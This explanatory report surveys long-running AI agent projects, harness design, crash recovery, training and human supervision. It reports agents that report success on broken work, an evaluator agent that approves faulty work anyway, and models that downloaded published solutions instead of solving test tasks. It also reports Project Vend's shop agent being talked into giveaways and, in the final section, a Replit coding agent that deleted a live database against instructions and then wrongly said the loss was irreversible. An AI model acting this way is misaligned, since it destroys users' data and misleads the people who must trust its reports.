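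By 23 January the browser could load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but well enough to use. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code for it. Agents had also used existing software for page layout, although the browser was meant to be new. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves.

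Lin wanted to study how large groups of agents work together and didn't intend anyone to use the browser. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a well-built program.

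The critic, embedding-shapes, then built a rival browser over three days by directing a single agent, which wrote 20,000 lines of code. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) found that it could display web pages, though, like Cursor's, it did less than a full browser. One person directing one agent seems to have achieved about as much as a great many unattended agents.

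Cursor's other long runs had more practical results. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's product from one interface framework to another. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review. In another, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted that code into its product.

### Failures that nobody notices

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks many apparent successes of this kind are really failures. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) calls the problem "silent failing", where an agent gets something wrong, reports success and builds its later work on the mistake. He names two examples, the browser and the compiler, and says neither worked. He recommends mutation testing, in which a tester plants faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them, and says this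 usually reveals a high chance that the code is broken without its owners realising.

Gorman has a good case against the browser as it stood in mid-January. His verdict on the compiler is too harsh, because it works well enough to build Linux, and Carlini published its faults himself, so it didn't fail silently. Gorman also gives no mutation-test results for either project. But the danger he describes is real. Carlini gave a similar warning that people see tests pass and assume the job is done when it rarely is, and METR found that code could pass a project's tests and still not be fit to use.

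Gorman goes further and says there is no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy over long periods. He wrote this in October 2026, after agents had completed two long mathematical projects, and he doesn't discuss either of them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents' task was to rewrite a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A group led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on this since 2024, with five years of funding.

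Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems, using roughly six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Anthropic used an internal model and hasn't published the real cost.

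According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean or mathematics. They occasionally encouraged the agents or set priorities, for example by asking them to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents drew on a great deal of earlier human work, following a published version of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

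Lean rejects faulty proofs but doesn't detect false statements, so an agent could waste days trying to prove one. To avoid this, agents usually checked one another's statements before starting work. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after arguing that it held in a certain case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement.

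The agents were also careful about reporting success. Their platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem separately. When it marked the last one as proved, an excited member of staff asked whether the whole thing was done, and an agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled everything as a single project and ran two outside checking tools, one of them an independent version of Lean's core, and the proof passed.

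Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. An agent searched the files for him and flagged about 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs. He found that they only set up a convenience.

His suspicion was reasonable, because the checker had a flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof of the same theorem, and Lean accepted it. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Anthropic's project had used versions 4.30 and 4.33. Buzzard still thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had relied on a trick, since their code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs. He also said that the project added nothing to mathematics itself, as hardly anyone had doubted Wiles's proof.

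### The Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours

OpenAI's agents found new mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

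The search took 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to write and check the proof in Lean. Running all 10,000 agents for the full 88 hours would add up to about 100 years of work. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

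The agents did the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff made several important decisions during the run. The staff had started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier ones, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They later shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. Partway through the run, they also switched the agents to a newer version of the model.

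Both the agents and a rival team relied heavily on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, had been using OpenAI's tools for closely related work, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't look at their data but couldn't entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped train its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit and how much of the approach the agents found themselves, but not whether the proof is correct.

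A smaller project at Anthropic needed much less direction. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. The run would have ended there if Sumner hadn't told it to try again, in a request that contained no mathematics. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents and found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis.

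### Running a shop and raising money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, called Claudius, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

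At the end of March, for reasons nobody established, the agent became confused about what it was. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees said it couldn't, it tried to contact Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that the date was 1 April, explained the episode to itself as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work.

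Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius used newer models and better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. A second agent acted as chief executive and cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Customers could still manipulate the system. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agents to give away stock, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

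The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives agents less specific goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat that the public can watch. The first four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it, and they collected about $2,000 in a month. Viewers could give them advice at the time, so the agents didn't raise the money entirely on their own. A later group had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They held an event in a San Francisco park with human help, and 23 people came.

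### How much does a verifier explain?

The cases suggest that agents succeed on long runs when a verifier can reject bad work, and struggle when success depends on judgment or on other people.

| Run | Agents | Time | Cost | What people did during the run | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote and revised tests | Test suites and real programs |
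| Browser | About 2,000 at peak | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Could only stop it | Compiler and screenshots, with errors allowed |
| Fermat | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | Set occasional priorities | Lean, for every theorem |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | Several million dollars | Moved agents and shared ideas | Lean, after the search |
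| Project Vend, first phase | 1 | About a month | Loss of about $200 | Restocked; customers haggled | Money in the account |
| AI Village, charity goal | 4 | About a month | – | Gave advice in the chat | Money raised |

The pattern broadly holds, but the shop also had a clear measure of success in its bank balance. The balance showed a bad sale only after it had happened, while Lean rejects a bad proof before anything depends on it. An agent can also retry a proof as often as its budget allows, but Claudius couldn't take back the cubes it had sold too cheaply. Claudius also dealt with customers who had reasons to mislead it.

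Automatic checks can reject bad work, but they don't organise the work, and some projects have stalled even with good checks in place. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, although Lean was available to check the proofs, because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped coordinating well. They succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to be proved. The compiler project also stalled despite thorough tests, once the program became too complicated for the model to change safely.

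Project Vend is the opposite kind of exception, since it improved without anything that could judge whether a decision was wise. Better models, records and routine checks were enough to prevent most losses, at least until customers deliberately tried to cause them. The Navier–Stokes run is harder to classify because Lean confirmed the answer only after the search had ended. Until then, agents and staff had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

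These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of the verifier, because the runs differed in other ways. Claudius began with a model from early 2025, while the mathematical runs used unreleased models from the second half of 2026 and far more computing power. The results from METR's few judgment tasks fit the hypothesis.

Comparing different qualities of the same piece of work gives better evidence, because the model and budget are the same. Lean verified that the Fermat proof is correct, but no check rejected repetitive or fragile code. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of lines elsewhere, and when the team updated Lean, 19% of the files needed individual repair. The browser could display pages, which its agents could check against screenshots, but it scored very badly for maintainability. Carlini assigned some agents to remove duplicate code and criticise the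 compiler's design, and he judged the quality of its code "reasonable", though well below an expert's.

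## What makes longer runs possible?

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean failed until their team gave them a shared map of what remained to be proved. The map showed every agent the state of the project but contained no new mathematics. Developers also extend runs by dividing work among agents, saving progress in case of a crash, and training models on longer tasks. Each technique prevents some failures but introduces others.

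### Keeping the state of the work outside the model

Compaction summaries can omit something the agent will need later, such as a standing rule, and it is hard to know in advance what that will be. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a complete log of the run outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. This makes the lost details recoverable, but something still has to prompt the agent to look for them.

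Compaction also did not stop what engineers at Anthropic called context anxiety, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish its work as it approached what it treated as its context limit. The engineers solved this with a *context reset*, which clears the context completely and starts a new session from a written handover.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a design built around such handovers. When its engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website, it typically failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving a half-finished feature that the next session had to figure out. Later, a new session would find much of the site already built and declare the job done.

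In the new design, the first session only prepares the project. It writes a list of features, more than 200 for the website, each with instructions for checking it and a mark showing that it doesn't work yet. It also creates a progress file, a script that starts the program, and a record in Git, a version-control system that stores successive states of the code. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, set out what each later session does:

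1. It finds the project folder and reads the progress file.
2. It starts the program and runs a quick test to make sure that it still works.
3. It chooses one feature that doesn't yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code in Git and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context.

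Working on one feature at a time makes it less likely that a session will run out of context halfway through. If a session is about to stop early, the list also shows what is still missing. But the agents depend on the list being right. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, said that the first session could commit later ones to hundreds of features based on mistaken design decisions. The engineers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

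Preventing a run from ending early doesn't necessarily make it succeed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 45 difficult programming tasks in three harnesses. In the harness without compaction, 11 attempts ended because the history no longer fitted in the context window. The harnesses with compaction lost at most one attempt this way, but the model still failed most of the same 11 tasks. Context management matters more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite another experiment in which improving it nearly doubled a small model's score in a 20,000-token window.

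### Planners, builders and critics

An agent that ticks off its own features can tick them off wrongly. Deng's Autopilot dealt with this by requiring tests that software can run, but many qualities of a program have no such test. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in visual design, and divided the job among three agents:

- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out technical details, since an early mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
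- The **generator** writes the program.
- The **evaluator** clicks through the running program as a user would, grades it, and sends it back if any grade falls below a fixed threshold.

Before each stage of the work, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one part of a program for making video games, they settled on 27 criteria.

Rajasekaran also gave the request for the game maker to a single agent running the same model, Opus 4.5. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent ran for 20 minutes and cost $9, while the team ran for six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The team's program produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

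This comparison rests on one pair of runs, and the team's run cost about 22 times as much. The team's advantage may therefore come partly from the extra computation rather than the division of labour. A fairer comparison would give the single agent $200 too, or let it make 22 attempts and keep the best.

The evaluator has its own weakness because it is also a language model. In early runs it found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran improved it over several rounds by reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement differed from a person's. It still missed faults in parts of the program it hadn't explored thoroughly. When the agents built a program for composing music, the evaluator couldn't judge the music because it could operate the controls but couldn't hear the result. Prabaker and Wilson report that the music was poor.

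The agents built the music program with a newer model, Opus 4.6, in about four hours for $124. Rajasekaran had removed the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end of the build, because the new model could work coherently for over two hours without them. The evaluator still found important gaps, including a record button that didn't record anything. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

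Dividing the work also gives each agent a fresh context. A *subagent* can read a lot of material for one part of a task and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which keeps the lead agent's context short. *Common Strategies for Context Management* reports that a team of this kind beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a much smaller gain from subagents, 2.8% over Opus 4.6's best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The tests are too different to show a trend, but the results are a reason not to expect the same benefit every time agents are added.

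A subagent's summary can leave out something important, as compaction can. Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with each other's work, as Carlini's 16 agents did on the C compiler.

### Surviving crashes and long waits

A run that takes weeks may outlast the computer process that started it. Kiran Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes durable execution, a way to continue after a crash. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program restarts from the beginning, but it skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record.

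Suppose the agent that orders stock for a manufacturer crashes at an awkward moment:

1. It collects quotes from suppliers, and the software saves them.
2. Two days later the manager approves a price, and the software saves the approval.
3. The agent sends the order, but the server crashes before the software can save the supplier's confirmation.
4. The program restarts and reads the quotes and the approval from the record. It finds no result for the order, so it sends the order again.

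The supplier may now have two orders. It would be no safer to assume that the first order arrived, because the server might have crashed just before sending it. In *Durable Task in the Real World*, a guide to Microsoft's durable-execution software, Dresher (2026) warns developers not to conclude from the saved history that each outside action happened exactly once.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to the action. The supplier's system ignores a second order with the same label. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that language models complicate this because they may answer differently when the program runs again, so it proposes saving every model output as well as every tool result. If the stock agent's software hadn't saved the model's choice of supplier, the restarted agent might choose another, whose system would have no record of the first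 order.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested such protections by deliberately interrupting agents' actions. The full system combined idempotency keys with a ledger of actions and a *reconciliation* step, which checks what happened in the outside system. In 200 cases where the full system crashed and then retried the action, it never repeated an effect. Each of the simpler systems repeated an effect 117 times.

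Besides preventing duplicates, the system had to determine whether an action had taken effect before a crash. When Xu switched off reconciliation, no duplicates appeared, but the system couldn't determine this in any of the 100 cases where the action had taken effect before the crash. With part of the ledger disabled, the system recovered in 200 of 300 cases, while the full system recovered in all 300. The trials used constructed cases on a single computer, so they show what each protection does but don't measure how often working agents fail.

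An agent also needs durability when it waits for people. Restate, which sells durable-execution software, points out that a timer should keep its remaining time after a restart, and that a process waiting a month for approval should use no computing resources while it waits. The system must also ensure that only one copy of the agent is running. Otherwise, an old process that everyone thought had crashed could resume work alongside its replacement.

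A system can also apply a person's approval to the wrong version of an agent's work. In *There Is No Now*, Andreenko (2026) imagines an agent that asks someone to review version 17 of a program, then writes version 18 while that person is still reading. When the person clicks "approve", the system releases version 18, which nobody has reviewed, and every part of the system reports success. Tying each approval to one exact version would prevent this, but durable execution doesn't do so automatically, so Dresher leaves it to the developer.

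Prakash likewise warns that a durable run isn't necessarily correct. A supplier may raise its price after the agent has placed the order, or developers may change the agent's code during the task. Durable execution also preserves mistakes, so if the agent has misread a quote, the restarted program will read the same error from the record and carry on.

### Training on long tasks

Models can also learn to handle longer tasks through reinforcement learning, but training becomes harder as the tasks grow. In the simplest version, the model attempts a task and receives one reward *R* at the end. Training then adjusts the model in the direction

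(*R* − *b*) × Σ ∇log *π*(*aₜ* | *cₜ*)

Here *b* is the average reward, and *π*(*aₜ* | *cₜ*) is the probability that the model gave to action *aₜ* in context *cₜ*. The symbol ∇ stands for the change to the model that would raise that probability fastest. Since *R* − *b* is the same for every step in a run, training makes every action in a successful run more likely and every action in a failed run less likely, whether or not the action affected the result. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called the *credit assignment* problem.

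If any error ruins a run, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete 3,000 steps only about 5% of the time. When training uses only the final result, each failed run discourages almost 3,000 correct actions along with the few wrong ones. These effects average out over enough runs, but that can take many runs. For example, if one choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 39,000 runs with that choice and 39,000 without it.

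The survey by Chen and colleagues found that researchers are responding with more frequent rewards. They may train a second model, called a process reward model, to score individual steps. A step's reward could be the change it makes to the estimated chance of success. If finding the cause of a bug raises the estimate from 40% to 70%, that step earns 0.3. A step that lowers the estimate loses as much as undoing it earns, so an agent can't build up reward by going in circles.

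The difficulty then lies in estimating progress, because an agent can learn to take steps that only look like progress. Chen and colleagues also warn that training and evaluation scores may rest on the same assumptions about progress. An evaluation that shares the training's mistaken assumptions would not reveal the problem.

Training on individual decisions can help. After such training, Shen and colleagues' supervising model raised agents' scores by more than three times as much as it had before. But the agents were doing search tasks, which are much shorter than a week of work, and the training changed only the supervisor.

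Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. The original models' scores varied much less between harnesses. A company that trains a model in its own harness may therefore see gains that disappear when customers use a different one.

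Better models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. Engineers at Anthropic had used resets to stop Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish near its context limit. When they moved to Opus 4.5, they found that the newer model didn't rush, so the resets were now "dead weight".

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

In one of the most careful comparisons, Liu and Han tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated the same combinations unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. They cut off internet access because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts in early trials.

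The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks some of the models solved, averaged over one to three runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness here. Changing the model typically changed the outcome of 26% of tasks, compared with 13% for changing the harness, which was the same as running the agent again. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, the harnesses Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

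Some combinations of model and harness did much better or worse than others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when the model's answer reached a length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the harness had no detectable effect on success, but each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

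Other studies have found far larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in a harness called SWE-Agent, but 34% in a general-purpose one. For GPT-5, the figures were 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) mentions differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, since ten runs of the same agent differed by at most 6 points in a study Liu and Han cite. A poor connection between the harness and the test may explain some of the gaps. In another study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Liu and Han also compared mature products, whose developers had already solved the basic problems of running a coding agent. The choice between good harnesses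 may matter little, even though a bad or badly connected one can severely limit what a good model achieves.

The same harness can also help one model and not another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banking rules. One Qwen model got 82.1% right in a harness that made it search for the bank's policy and 93.6% in one where a reviewer checked its work. The choice of harness had no detectable effect on one of the DeepSeek models. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore separates the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the *interaction* between them and the variation between repeated runs. When the interaction is large, the harness's effect depends heavily on the model, so it can't be given as a fixed share of the result.

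The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure, models with higher average scores varied much less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation. On another, the correlation was +0.16, which suggests little or no relationship.

Over longer periods, the model seems to account for more of the progress. METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Prabaker and Wilson note that these measurements used a minimal harness. When METR changed its own software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by about a third and o3's fell, so a twelvefold increase would be hard to attribute to the harness.

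These experiments can't settle the question for runs that last days. Most of Liu and Han's hardest tasks take a person between one and four hours, so a good model may finish them without a progress file or a fresh session. The harness probably matters more once the work no longer fits in one context window, as the Fermat agents' early failures suggest. Testing this properly would require repeated long runs with the same model in different harnesses. At the price of Carlini's compiler, just under $20,000 a run, ten runs in each of two harnesses would cost nearly $400,000.

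## How much human help do agents still need?

Most agents in use never run for days, because a person stops or corrects them long before that. Some of the best records of how often people intervene come from AI companies, whose own staff use agents heavily.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on agents used in the company's research organisation. Among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

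A follow-up in November counted only the tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks this way in October, up from 23% in March, and that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

A task that succeeded after one correction counts as a success in the September figures but not in the November ones. In March, agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If more than half of their successes on these tasks had help, they must have succeeded on more than 26% in total.

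How much help agents needed depended heavily on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the lower figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% can include tasks that agents finished after a correction.

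### How OpenAI classified the tasks

For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Although leaving out the small samples removes noise, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could bias the result. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can't determine the outcome of 30, and agents succeed on 35 of the other 70. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 65%. The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because agents tend to do worse on work whose success is hard to define.

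Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. Agents needed the least help with monitoring. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the overall success rate from about 30% to 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved.

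This example exaggerates the effect, because real delegation covers many more kinds of work. Researchers also began to delegate higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. The rise from 23% to 46% therefore measures how well OpenAI's staff and agents worked together, and better models may account for only part of it.

People still made most of the important decisions. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed in the autumn criticised the agents' research judgement. Researchers also had a lot to supervise, as agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on supervision would have had about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

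### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

The technology writer Ramez Naam used these figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons. The estimates cover more models by using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

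Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, both at 80% success, compare estimates with internal results for matching models. Naam also compared both companies' internal horizons with a 26.7-hour estimate for the most advanced AI on 1 September. That estimate was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

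Agents can have a horizon of 12 minutes and still finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks alone, because the 12 minutes is an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than a 50% one. The table's figures come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published percentages, treating all tasks in a given range as if they took the same time, either 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
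| Completed alone, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Completed alone, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. The table also fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. But the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured on its own tasks.

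The size of the gap therefore depends on the success rate. In METR's newest results, leading models have a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. That is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, a smaller gap than Naam's but still very large.

Naam's essay lists three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor substitute for a measured horizon. Naam's ratios for matching models imply a benchmark horizon of between six and seven hours at 80% success. METR has generally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours would suggest an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours. The index therefore gives a reasonable answer for these models. The estimate of 26.7 hours looks less secure, so the ratios of 33 and 41 deserve more weight than those of 133 and 177.

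Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, but that wouldn't explain the gap at OpenAI, whose own models are among those with week-long horizons on METR's tasks. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings itself. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

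The last objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. This matters a great deal at high success rates, because if a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can complete more than 80%. If that was true of OpenAI's tasks in October, counting only the possible ones would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. The benchmark estimate would still be about nine times as long as that.

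Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in what was measured. METR gives an agent complete instructions and lets it finish or fail, while a researcher at OpenAI may step in to clarify the request or add something new. METR's human times are probably also longer, because they come from people new to the task. Naam's ratios therefore reflect more than a difference in ability.

### How people supervise a coding agent

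In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar gap. It examined how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, and how other companies' agents used its models. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributed part of it to users' increasing trust and ambition. Anthropic compared these turns with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledged that the two aren't directly comparable, but concluded that models could handle more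 autonomy than people gave them.

People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

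Anthropic interpreted this as users moving from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that users watch carefully. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The rate could therefore rise from 5% to 9% because users switched off approvals, even if they were paying less attention than before.

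People don't always step in because the agent has failed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people already had enough help to continue on their own.

Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. An agent that asks at the right moment takes less work to supervise, but Anthropic didn't establish that Claude's questions were necessary or well timed.

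Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This supports Anthropic's view that people can safely give agents more freedom as models improve. OpenAI's later figures show the limits of that view, since its researchers ran agents for dozens of hours a day and still had many tasks that agents couldn't finish alone.

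### Two deletions that nobody approved

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but Lemkin was able to restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep live databases separate from the ones agents use during development.

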